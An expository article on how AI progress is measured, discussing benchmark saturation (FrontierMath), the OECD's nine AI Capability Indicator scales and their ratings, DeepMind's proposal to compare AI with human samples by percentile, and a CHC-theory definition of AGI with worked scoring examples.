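# Measuring AI progress by human capabilities and job requirements

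## What benchmark scores leave out

Researchers and companies track the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and the result is usually the percentage of items a system got right. Benchmarks cost little to run, let people compare two systems directly on the same questions, and give a rough picture of change from year to year. They do not show which human abilities a system has or which jobs it could do, so economists, psychologists and computer scientists have looked for other measures. Some researchers rate or test AI on separate human abilities, while others start with descriptions of what jobs require or with samples of the work itself.

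The terms capability, task and occupation recur throughout this research. A capability is an ability that a system uses in many tasks, such as reasoning or social understanding. Evaluators can't observe a capability directly, so they infer it from performance. A task is a unit of work with a recognisable result, such as preparing an invoice. An occupation is a kind of job, and it can be described as a set of tasks and the abilities they require. For example, bookkeepers prepare invoices, which requires arithmetic, reading, and some sense of what to do when the order and the delivery note don't match.

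### How a score comes about

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, scores only a model's final answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can reason and run Python code within a limit of one million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). It must then submit a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong or missing one earns 0. A model therefore gets no credit for a good idea if it makes a slip at the end, but full credit if it reaches the right answer by a lucky shortcut.

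If a benchmark has N items, and x_i is 1 when the system gets item i right and 0 when it does not, the score is

S = (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_N) / N.

A benchmark's total score shows how many items a system failed, but not which ones. Suppose an office-skills benchmark has 100 items, 25 for each of four abilities, and two systems take it.

| What the items test | Items | System A right | System B right |
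|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Finding details in a long contract | 25 | 25 | 8 |
| Planning several steps ahead | 25 | 23 | 22 |
| Working out what a customer wants | 25 | 7 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 80 |

System A and System B both score 80%, but those totals don't show that System A would be a poor choice for a complaints desk or that System B would be a poor choice for checking leases.

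Real systems also differ, though less starkly. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads this index with 166 points, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable leads with 167 points to Astra's 164. Even two runs of one model can reach the same total by solving different problems. Epoch AI reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4* that it ran GPT-5 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, twice on the hardest part of FrontierMath. The model solved six problems each time and eight different problems in total, so only four were common to both runs.

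### Saturation

A benchmark saturates when the best systems get nearly everything right, so it can no longer distinguish between them or measure further progress. FrontierMath was created because older mathematics tests had saturated. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), recounts its history. Epoch AI worked with more than 60 mathematicians on original, unpublished problems and released the first set in November 2024, when leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, thought AI might be unable to solve the hardest ones for several years.

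Models improved faster than that, and in July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems, most of them from professors and postdoctoral researchers. Epoch AI asked participants in its 2025 symposium to bring a problem that would test mastery of a technique from their own research. According to 量子位, each contributor spent some weeks on a short piece of research and condensed it into a question whose answer a computer could check. Epoch AI warned on its website at one point that AI might not be able to solve some of these problems for decades.

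At launch the best score was about 5%, according to 量子位. A few days later, Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that the best model scored 6.3% and most other leading models scored 0%. The two top scores differ by less than one problem, since Epoch AI scored models on the 48 problems it had not made public. New records followed quickly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31%, or 15 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On a revised set in the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%.

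In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which is consistent with 40 correct answers on the 41 non-public problems in the revised set. It also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and 量子位 reported that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, makes the same claim with the score rounded to 98%. Scores on the test rose from near the bottom of the scale to near the top in fourteen months.

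These scores are not quite comparable. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold because models kept running out of tokens. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in a May 2026 notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. By June the figure was 42%, and in Tier 4 alone Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7. Some of the errors had made models lose points they had earned. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also reports that in January 2026 a grader fault was found to have hidden correct answers from five model configurations. Part of the rise from 38% to 83% may therefore come from repaired problems. The published scores do not show how much, but changes to 19 problems cannot explain the whole rise from 3 solved to 40.

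Small numbers of items also add noise to benchmark scores. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 non-public Tier 4 problems, which could have given its models an unfair advantage. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved only 25% of those 28 problems, compared with 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld, and Epoch AI did not find the difference statistically significant. This gives some reassurance about the model, but it also means that a gap of 30 percentage points on a benchmark this small can be due to chance.

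A saturated benchmark is usually replaced by a harder one, on which scores start again near zero. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures from a well-known collection that were still open in August 2026. To score, a system must prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra scored 3% and four other AI systems scored 0%. A reader who sees only the headline percentages would therefore find that Astra scored both 98% and 3% in research mathematics in the same season.

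### What the items demand

The two figures no longer look contradictory once it is clear which abilities each test requires, and at what level. Benchmarks rarely include that information. Their items have a subject label, such as mathematics or law, and sometimes a difficulty tier, but the subject label doesn't identify the abilities an item requires. An item on contract law may require legal knowledge, careful reading, logic, or all three, and a system that fails it may lack any one of them.

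Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which describes a method for grading test items by the abilities they require, reports that many benchmarks do not isolate the ability they are supposed to measure. A test of logical reasoning may also depend heavily on specialised knowledge or on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Other benchmarks cover only a narrow band of difficulty. As a result, the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on another. This may explain much of the public disagreement over whether AI can reason, since each side can cite a reasoning test that supports its view.

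My invented table was simpler than real benchmarks in this respect, because each item tested only one ability. If System B had needed to find the customers' wishes in long letters, its weakness with long documents would also have lowered its score for understanding customers.

### Jobs and people

Benchmark designers usually pick items because they are hard and have one right answer that a computer can check, so the items in a typical benchmark are not a random sample of the work in any job. A score of 80% would estimate the share of a bookkeeper's work that a system gets right only if the items were drawn at random from everything a bookkeeper does in a year.

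The arithmetic is simple. Let w_k be the share of a job's work that draws on ability k, and p_k the system's success rate on that kind of item. The share of the job's work that it would get right is then the weighted sum

w_1·p_1 + w_2·p_2 + … + w_K·p_K.

A benchmark also has weights, but they depend on the mix of items it happens to contain. In the invented example, each ability has a weight of 25%. Suppose a complaints desk's work is 10% arithmetic, 10% contract reading, 20% planning and 60% understanding customers. System A would then get about 55% of the work right and System B about 91%. For a lease checker, whose work is 60% contract reading, 20% arithmetic, 10% planning and 10% understanding customers, the figures are 92% for System A and 58% for System B. Even this calculation is generous to the method, because it treats work as separate items and assumes that failing one doesn't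 affect the others.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has tested the school skills of 15-year-olds for 25 years. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* observes that ChatGPT outperforms most students on those tests, and asks whether AI can manage a rowdy classroom, place a tile on a roof or negotiate a contract. OpenAI's o1 model, for example, scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, but the OECD's view is that nobody really knows which human abilities such a score implies.

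Many benchmarks report no human baseline, meaning the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same items. An early OpenAI test of school arithmetic did have one. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that children between nine and twelve scored 60% and the AI system scored 55%. The children's result shows that what might look like a failing grade was only a little below the score of a group most readers can picture. The choice of group matters, though. OpenAI's researchers thought a bright middle-school student should solve every problem, and the system was far below that standard. Epoch AI estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, which conveys the difficulty but doesn't measure how many specialists would succeed.

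### Capabilities or tasks

There are two alternatives to measuring AI progress with a single percentage score. One is to measure how far AI has come on each of several human abilities, as the OECD does with its AI Capability Indicators, nine scales with five levels each. The other is to measure AI against what jobs require, using sources such as O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of about 900 occupations, or direct trials such as GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on samples of professional work.

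OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* argues for measuring AI by human capabilities. It acknowledges that labour economists learned a lot by studying tasks instead of whole occupations, because a new technology affects tasks within the same occupation quite differently. But a modern economy contains thousands or tens of thousands of distinct tasks, too many for policymakers to track AI's progress on each. Most tasks also require several abilities, which AI may master at different times, so knowing that AI fails at a task doesn't reveal which abilities it lacks. There are far fewer basic capabilities than tasks. Human abilities also change little over time, so a scale based on them should stay useful as AI systems change.

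The opposing view is that only performance on the task itself shows that a system can do it. Evaluators can inspect a finished invoice, but they have to infer a capability. The task may require something missing from the list of capabilities, or a system may have every ability on the list and fail to use them together. Employers can infer a lot about people from a few abilities, since an applicant who reads and reasons well almost certainly also notices when a customer is angry. They can't assume the same of AI systems. The OECD's own first ratings, which cover systems up to the end of 2024, illustrate the difficulty. Large language models earned the top rating in language, and systems of a different type, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, earned it in creativity, but a job that requires both abilities needs them in the same worker.

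This objection is right about any single decision to hand work to an AI system. A firm that wants to know whether a system can prepare its invoices should have it prepare some. But task tests also require an inference, from the fifty invoices in the trial to the next one, and they provide very little evidence about the thousands of tasks that nobody has tried. The disagreement is about how far test results generalize, and researchers can study that by checking whether a system's capability levels predict its success on unfamiliar tasks. Microsoft reports about 88% accuracy in such predictions for models including GPT-4o. This gives some support to the OECD's side, although the tasks were test items and not days of paid work. The capability view seems the only workable one for a ministry planning schooling years ahead, since no list of today's tasks will fit the jobs its pupils eventually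 take.

Both approaches still use benchmarks. The OECD's scales are based on benchmark results that a group of 30 experts linked to human abilities, and on expert judgement where no good test existed. Microsoft's researchers graded the demands of items in existing benchmarks. To go beyond an ordinary score, an evaluator can choose items from real work instead of for their difficulty, record which abilities each one needs, give the same items to a stated group of people, or report several levels instead of one average. None of these steps fixes a faulty item, so a problem with a wrong answer key, like those Epoch AI found in FrontierMath, will distort a capability profile just as it distorts a percentage.

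## Expert ratings of AI on scales of human ability

In June 2025 the OECD released its AI Capability Indicators, the nine scales on which experts rate AI against human abilities. Seven of the scales cover language, problem solving, creativity, social interaction, vision, manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence (acting independently in a physical setting). The other two combine related abilities. One covers metacognition and critical thinking, and the other covers knowledge, learning and memory. Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as keyword search, and AI at level 5 would reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The OECD calls this first version a beta and has asked AI researchers and policymakers for feedback.

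The scales grew out of the OECD's AI and the Future of Skills project, which had earlier used tests written for people. Experts judged how AI would do on tests of adult skills and on occupational tasks. Britta Rüschoff used materials from a German office that develops examination tasks in her chapter for an earlier OECD volume. In July 2023 the project published a comparison of GPT with 15-year-olds on the OECD's school tests.

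The OECD now values such tests mainly as a source of ideas for new AI tests. One difficulty is that, as the OECD observes, problem-solving tests often leave out the tacit knowledge that human experts depend on and their ability to make sense of messy everyday situations.

### Building the scales

Thirty experts in computer science, psychology and assessment developed the scales. For each scale, a few of them decided what makes the ability hard for AI. The language team chose six dimensions: the meaning a system can handle, whether it works with text or speech, how many languages it covers, what knowledge it can use, how well it reasons, and how it learns. They then described five levels in order of difficulty. The OECD wanted the levels to differ in kind, so that moving up a level would mark a breakthrough rather than a few more percentage points on a test.

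The experts next looked for the highest level at which existing systems performed robustly. Twenty-five researchers from AI, psychology and education reviewed the results in late 2024. Some judged the whole framework, and others judged a single scale in their own field.

Ideally, people and AI systems would take the same formal tests for every ability. The OECD says that such tests don't yet exist in many areas, so its experts also used competitions and analyses of individual systems, and relied on their own judgement where they had nothing better. The amount of judgement they needed varied greatly. For vision, Robert Fisher, Anthony Cohn and Christopher Lochhead rated a sample of 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half were at level 2, a substantial number at levels 1 and 3, three at level 4 and none at level 5. They also collected judgements on 32 component abilities, such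 as detecting an object or analysing its motion, from the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT.

Vision and creativity both received a 3, but the vision rating deserves more trust because the evidence on creativity was much thinner. No comprehensive test of creativity exists, so the experts relied on examples of what current systems can produce. For knowledge, learning and memory, Christian Lebiere considered what kinds of information each AI system design can store, retrieve and learn.

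### The five levels of manipulation

A robot at level 1 of Elena Messina's scale for manipulation moves rigid objects of simple shape along fixed paths. Her example is a warehouse robot that takes cereal boxes from locations it has learned and puts them in cases. It usually fails if anything is out of place.

A robot at level 2 can handle objects that lie anywhere within a known area, with some clutter around them, and a few of the objects can be soft. For example, it can pick toy blocks off a table and put them in a container. It has trouble handling elastic or slippery objects, turning an object to an exact angle, and sliding an object into a tight space.

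Setting a table for a meal is a level 3 task. The robot must pick out the right objects among others, cope with shiny or slippery surfaces, and work to a moderate time limit. Unloading a dishwasher is a level 4 task. A robot at this level can handle items that partly hide each other or have moving parts. It meets strict deadlines but is less efficient than a person, and it may need someone to confirm what it is doing. At level 5, a robot matches a skilled human in any surroundings. It could join a search and rescue operation or help someone get dressed, and it would refuse tasks beyond its ability.

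The experts put the state of the art at level 2. Their typical example is the factory robot arm, which is good at picking up and placing known objects under controlled conditions but struggles with objects that are fragile, irregular or in unexpected places. The OECD warns against concluding that jobs are safe from such robots, since a factory can standardise its parts and surroundings until level 2 is good enough.

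### The ratings of November 2024

The experts finalised all nine ratings in November 2024. The table lists each rating with the systems that received it. The last column gives the levels for large language models (LLMs), the type of system behind ChatGPT, where the OECD rated them.

| Domain | Best AI of any type | Systems at that level | LLMs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | GPT-4o and similar LLMs | 3, barely |
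| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's AIBO robot | 2 |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic planning and checking programs | Nearer 1 for the kinds of problem handled |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero | 2 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The most advanced LLMs | 2 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | LLMs and related generative AI | 3 |
| Vision | 3 | The best specialised vision systems | – |
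| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms | – |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots; industrial automation | – |

Two systems at the same level can have little in common. GPT-4o and AIBO are both at level 2 in social interaction. GPT-4o has a strong social memory but no body or sense of identity, while AIBO has a body and a basic identity but is much worse at solving social problems. Their shared level would be of almost no help to a care home choosing between them.

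In problem solving, as in creativity, the headline rating is about one level above what LLMs could do. Kenneth Forbus and Patrick Kyllonen ordered the scale by how much of the work someone has done before the system starts. At level 1, a person has already put the problem into precise terms, such as equations or logical constraints. A level 2 problem is stated in the usual concepts of a professional field, and a level 3 problem in everyday language. A level 4 system has to detect, in a complicated social situation, that there is a problem to solve. At level 5, the problems are unstructured, draw on several fields and affect one another.

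Symbolic AI, an older type of program that follows explicit rules and logic, earned the level 2 rating. These programs outperform people at planning logistics and checking designs for errors. LLMs can take in a problem stated in everyday words, which is a level 3 ability. But the experts found them too brittle for a level 3 rating, partly because they hallucinate, or present invented information as fact. The OECD put LLMs closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem they could handle. The experts held the same view of the preview version of o1, an early model that OpenAI built to reason at length before answering.

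The scale distinguishes kinds of problem and gives a system little credit for solving harder problems of the same kind. FrontierMath problems, for example, are extremely hard, but mathematicians state them in the normal terms of their field, which fits the description of level 2. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the hardest tier is a good reason to move LLMs up to level 2 in problem solving. It would not by itself raise the overall rating, because symbolic programs had already brought that to 2 in 2024. This way of grading is sensible for someone who wants to know whether AI could run a ward or a classroom, where problems don't come already written down, though a mathematician might find it absurd.

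### How LLMs reached level 3 in language

Since each level combines several dimensions, the experts needed a rule for systems that meet only part of a description. According to the OECD, a system must consistently and reliably show most aspects of the capability described at a level. A few vision applications had some level 4 abilities, but none performed reliably enough for that rating.

In language, the experts placed LLMs at the threshold between levels 2 and 3. They found that LLMs had the knowledge, the range of languages and the ability to improve through fine-tuning (further training on selected material) that level 3 requires, but that they reasoned poorly, hallucinated, and could not learn from experience while in use. The experts gave LLMs a 3 because they decided that the strengths covered "most" of the level 3 description.

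Some of these objections seem out of place at level 3. On the full language scale, continuous learning first appears at level 4 and critical thinking at level 5, while fine-tuning is enough for level 3. Poor reasoning is the one objection that clearly applies, but its force depends on which OECD description is used. In the short description beside the rating, level 3 systems have "advanced logical and social reasoning ability", whereas the full scale requires only "some forms of problem solving, logic and social reasoning". GPT-4o seems to meet the full scale's wording fairly comfortably, but a rating of 3 looks generous under the short description.

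The OECD also gives a second version of the rule in its chapter on method, where it writes that AI at a given level can simulate "all aspects" of the capability up to that level, though a particular system may lack some of them. A strict reading of "all" would probably have left language at level 2, because the OECD named no other system that made up for the LLMs' weak reasoning.

The rating for metacognition is uncertain too. The OECD rates AI at level 2 but also reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally performed at levels 2 to 3. A difference of one level is large when every rating is a 2 or a 3, so the scales would be more informative if each rating came with a range.

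### Problems with comparing levels

The OECD acknowledges that the ratings cluster at 2 and 3 mainly because of how the experts wrote the scales. They divided each ability into major steps, then put the steps AI had already taken at the lower levels and the remaining ones at the top. A domain in which AI was close to human performance and one in which it was far behind could therefore both get a 2 or a 3. So the higher rating for vision than for manipulation doesn't show that machine vision is closer to human vision than robot hands are to human hands. There is also no reason to think that the step from 2 to 3 is as large on one scale as on another. This matters too for *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a working paper that compares the levels with what occupations require.

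Comparisons over time on a single scale are safer than comparisons between scales. If robots went from handling toy blocks to setting tables, the move from level 2 to level 3 would show a specific improvement, regardless of any change in vision. But one set of ratings can't show a trend, so much of the value of the 2025 edition depends on the next one.

Eliminating hallucination would meet a condition for level 5 on two scales and for level 3 on another. On the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, systems overcome hallucination at level 5. The language scale also places critical thinking, which a system would need to recognize its own fabrications, at level 5. The metacognition scale places critical evaluation of one's own knowledge at level 3.

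The OECD attributes this to differing views among its experts about how hard the problem is, and says the scales may need harmonising. It also argues that the scales remind the public that hallucination is only one of several obstacles to human-level performance. That is fair, but it doesn't help readers compare the scales. The experts cited hallucination as a weakness of LLMs in both language and problem solving, so those two ratings partly count the same flaw twice.

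The human standard also varies between scales. At level 4 in creativity, AI matches the general population and can write a funny, personal wedding speech. At level 5 it matches world-class creators, with examples such as an international bestseller and a fashion style that dominates the market. Very few people could reach that level. The level 5 example in metacognition is an assistant that has to find a file whose name refers to an eclipse, or something similar, and email it to Jason. The assistant must decide how close a match is close enough and whether it has access to the email system. Most office workers could do this.

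The OECD lists this problem among its limitations and plans either to make the human comparison consistent or to vary it deliberately. Until it does, its claim that AI is well behind humans on every scale is hard to interpret. None of the scales has a measured human baseline. The OECD also suggests that artificial general intelligence could be defined as reaching level 5 on all nine scales, and contrasts this with Google DeepMind's definition of superhuman AI as outperforming all humans. Under the OECD's definition, an AI system might have to write a bestseller to count as generally intelligent, though few people would require that of a human.

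### Updates since 2024

The ratings are nearly two years old. The OECD left OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, stronger reasoning models than the o1 preview, for the next edition, along with the agents of 2025. Agents are systems that use software tools to carry out a series of steps. The ratings also predate the agents of 2026.

The metacognition rating is probably among the most out of date. The example for level 4 is an assistant that does some paperwork and must work out whether it has all the attachments or needs to ask someone for them. Developers now build agents for this kind of task, but success at mathematics doesn't show whether the agents do it reliably enough for a 4. The ratings for robots are harder to judge, because progress in language models need not carry over to physical tasks such as handling wet dishes.

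The OECD planned to develop an update procedure during 2025 and publish the first update in early 2026. No updated ratings had turned up by early October 2026, though they may exist elsewhere. The project's web page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, lists publications up to May 2026 and presents the exposure measure as new, but doesn't announce new ratings. The available indicators are judgements about GPT-4o and its contemporaries, not about the current state of AI.

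The OECD has published a technical report with more detail on the nine scales and its response to early criticism. It also contains a draft scale for consciousness, which the OECD had left out of the beta. The report does not update the 2024 ratings.

Other plans are meant to improve the weak evidence. The OECD opened an online repository where researchers can submit benchmarks for its experts to assess. It also planned a standing panel of experts, starting in 2026, who would answer monthly questions about abilities that public benchmarks don't cover. This panel is modeled on one at the University of Chicago that regularly polls economists. If the OECD publishes the spread of answers, readers will see where the experts disagree, which the beta's single-digit ratings don't show. Another group would study research plans in the field and try to anticipate which missing abilities AI might gain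 next.

Developing new tests will take longest. The OECD intended to hold a workshop in 2026 to identify levels that lack good tests or competitions, and to begin developing new ones in 2027. The need is greatest at the top of the scales. For manipulation, Messina found 11 benchmark tasks at the lower levels but none that covered level 4 or 5 comprehensively. Unless new tests are ready in time, the experts will have to rely more on their own judgement as robots improve.

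## Comparing AI with samples of people, faculty by faculty

The OECD's experts had no measured human results to compare AI with, so they had to judge what people can do. In March 2026, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, proposed a more direct method in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Under the proposed method, evaluators would give the same tests to AI systems and a large sample of adults, then count how many of the adults each system outscores.

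Burnell and colleagues divide these abilities into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions, which include planning, holding back impulses and changing approach. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, need several basic faculties at once. All ten describe what a system can do, regardless of how it works internally. This is why memory is a single faculty, as the usual division into short-term and long-term memory describes the human brain and may not fit a machine.

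The OECD gives creativity its own scale, but Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties because they doubt that anyone can isolate it and grade it objectively. They also leave out speed, which depends partly on hardware and network connections, though they want evaluators to record it.

### From test to percentile

Evaluators begin with tasks that each target one faculty. Every faculty needs tasks in several formats, since a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score. Some tasks should be easy for people but hard for AI. The tasks stay private so that systems can't learn the answers in training. An independent third party audits the tasks and the results, which is sensible because the company proposing the tests also builds systems that will take them.

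The adults then do the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. Tools matter because Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including any built-in search engine or calculator. If a system can look up the date of a battle online, a history quiz measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Giving people the same search engine makes the comparison fairer, but the quiz still doesn't measure memory.

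With both sets of results, evaluators can place the system within the human distribution. If n people took the tests for a faculty and m of them scored lower than the system, its percentile is

100 × m / n.

The ten percentiles form the system's cognitive profile. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness, according to Burnell and colleagues, while one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. They also ask for a margin of uncertainty around each score, partly because a generative AI system may do a task well once and badly the next time. The only profiles in their paper are of three hypothetical systems.

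### What the Kaggle competition produced

Few good tests existed for half of the faculties, so *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests. It offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries closed on April 16, and results were due on June 1. No official list of winners had turned up by early October 2026, but two winning teams have described their tests.

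GAUGE, a test of metacognition, won one of the four grand prizes, according to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' employer, Eros Innovation. The test measures how accurately a model judges its own confidence and whether it declines to answer when unsure. The winners ran it on eight leading models, but the press release gives no scores.

There is a good reason to test behaviour here. A model may report that it is 60% sure of an answer and then proceed as if it were certain. The blogger zxsimon, in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, suggests using bets instead, since a choice with something at stake reveals how much confidence the model acts on. Suppose a right answer wins a dollars, a wrong one loses b dollars, and declining to answer costs nothing. A player who wants the highest average winnings should answer only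 if the probability p of being right satisfies

p·a > (1 − p)·b, which means p > b / (a + b).

If a right answer wins $1 and a wrong one loses $4, answering makes money on average only when the chance of being right is above 80%. If a model gives its confidence as 60% and still answers, its decision is inconsistent with that estimate.

zxsimon and a partner won a prize in the executive-functions track for Turn Bench, a set of simple games. In the farm games, the player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes midway. One model, Claude Haiku, had spent five days of game time on a farm that could no longer be ready. It wrote that this was a critical mistake, then that it had to finish what it had started, and went on building. In the battle games, the player has to find out by trial which creatures beat which. Some leading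 models found Turn Bench surprisingly hard, though all five people who tried the battle games found them trivial.

*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (Lothian, 2026) describes another entry in the same track, which has models draw up staff rotas. A conventional program computes the best possible rota, and each model's rota is scored from 0 to 100 against it. The average over all models was 81.5 on small rotas, 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones, which have up to 3,360 slots. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 100.0, 98.9 and 53.8. Lothian's test is unusually close to a real office task, and it shows the size at which each model's planning starts to fail. But the scores only measure how close a rota is to the best possible one. Most people might score far below 53.8 on the large rotas, and without a human sample nobody can give the model a percentile.

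### Ten domains from a theory of human intelligence

The most recent published scores of real systems date from October 2025 and appear in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll.

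CHC theory is based on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of related tests. Researchers give many tests to many people and calculate how strongly each pair of scores rises and falls together. If people who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well on a quiz about history, the researchers look for a common ability behind both. In the simplest version, a person's standardised score on test j is

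x_j = λ_j·F + e_j,

where F is the person's level on the common ability, λ_j (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on it, and e_j is everything else. The correlation between tests j and k is then λ_j·λ_k. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. CHC theory arranges the resulting groups in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and narrow abilities such as induction at the bottom. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, almost all major clinical intelligence tests have moved towards this structure since the late 1990s.

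Their definition has ten domains worth 10 points each, so the total is also a percentage.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
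| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics even though GPT-5 Pro could solve only a few of FrontierMath's hardest problems at the time. The mathematics domain covers only what a well-educated adult might know, from arithmetic to calculus, so progress beyond that level earns no points.

Both models did worst on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what one has recently learned. Its tests include remembering the gist of a story and applying a person's corrections consistently over time without a reminder. An office assistant with this weakness might be told on Monday that a client wants invoices in euros and need to be told again on Tuesday.

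Hendrycks and colleagues scored only these two models, and GPT-5 is now more than a year old. Their table can't show whether the leading systems of 2026 still lack long-term memory storage.

### How a zero disappears

If d_k is the percentage a system achieves in domain k, the AGI score is the plain average

(d_1 + d_2 + … + d_10) / 10.

GPT-5 scored 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30 percent in the ten domains, an average of 57%. A system that scored 57% in every domain would have the same average, but it could store some new memories, which GPT-5 could not. A future system that scored 100% in nine domains and 0% in memory storage would average 90%. A person with that profile would need constant care, but most readers would take the score to mean that the system was almost an AGI.

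GPT-5's total would drop from 57% to 44% if memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally. CHC theory can't determine which weights are right. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an analysis of competing definitions of AGI, points out that psychologists developed the theory independently of any judgment about AI, whereas the weights and the adapted tests are later choices that need to be disclosed.

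Other averages can penalise uneven profiles. The geometric mean multiplies the ten percentages and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero, which hides a lot of progress. A milder rule averages the square roots of the percentages and squares the result. This gives GPT-4 15% and GPT-5 49%, while a system with 57% in every domain still gets 57%.

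### Who is the reference human?

An AGI score of 100% means that a system can solve every task in the definition, not that it outperformed a group of people who took the same tests. Burnell and colleagues cite this definition among earlier efforts that lacked robust comparisons with human performance.

The sample questions for general knowledge range from what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete to the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Many specialists in one of these fields would struggle with questions from the others. Hendrycks and colleagues say they don't want a superhuman sum of everything educated people know, but some well-educated adults would probably fall short of full marks on this list. If so, 100% is a higher standard than their definition suggests.

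Burnell and colleagues call more specifically for a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. They reason that real-world situations involve knowledge that people usually develop through schooling. The requirement also makes the comparison harder for AI, since leaving out people with less schooling will usually raise the median.

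Even a well-chosen general sample can mislead an employer. Suppose a test of numerical reasoning has 40 questions. Adults with a secondary education average 22 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 6. Trained bookkeepers average 33, with a standard deviation of 3. An AI system gets 28. Its distance from each group's average, in standard deviations, is

(28 − 22) / 6 = 1 for the adults, and (28 − 33) / 3 = −1.67 for the bookkeepers.

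If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the system beats about 84% of the adults and about 5% of the bookkeepers. These figures are invented, but a similar gap will appear wherever training makes a large difference. An accounting firm needs the comparison with bookkeepers, but a government that wants to know whether AI could help ordinary people with their tax forms may learn more from the general sample. Burnell and colleagues say a system also needs testing on the actual workflow before anyone deploys it.

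A system that scores above the median on each of ten faculties may match far fewer than half of people on all ten at once, because hardly anyone is average at everything. Burnell and colleagues say that such a system can match at least half of the sample, which is true of each faculty taken separately. If every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, a system exactly at the median on all ten would match or beat about 9% of people on every faculty. Another 9% would beat the system on every faculty, and the remaining 82% would be better than it at some and worse at others.

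### Recruiting and paying the sample

Published human baselines differ greatly in quality. Turn Bench had five testers. If all five find a game easy, we can rule out only that more than about 45% of people would fail it, at the usual 95% confidence level and assuming the five were a random sample. If a system is near the human median on a faculty, a sample of 100 people is enough to estimate its percentile to within about 10 points, and a sample of 1,000 to within about 3. The top of the scale is harder to measure, because the 99th percentile in a sample of 100 depends on the scores of one or two people.

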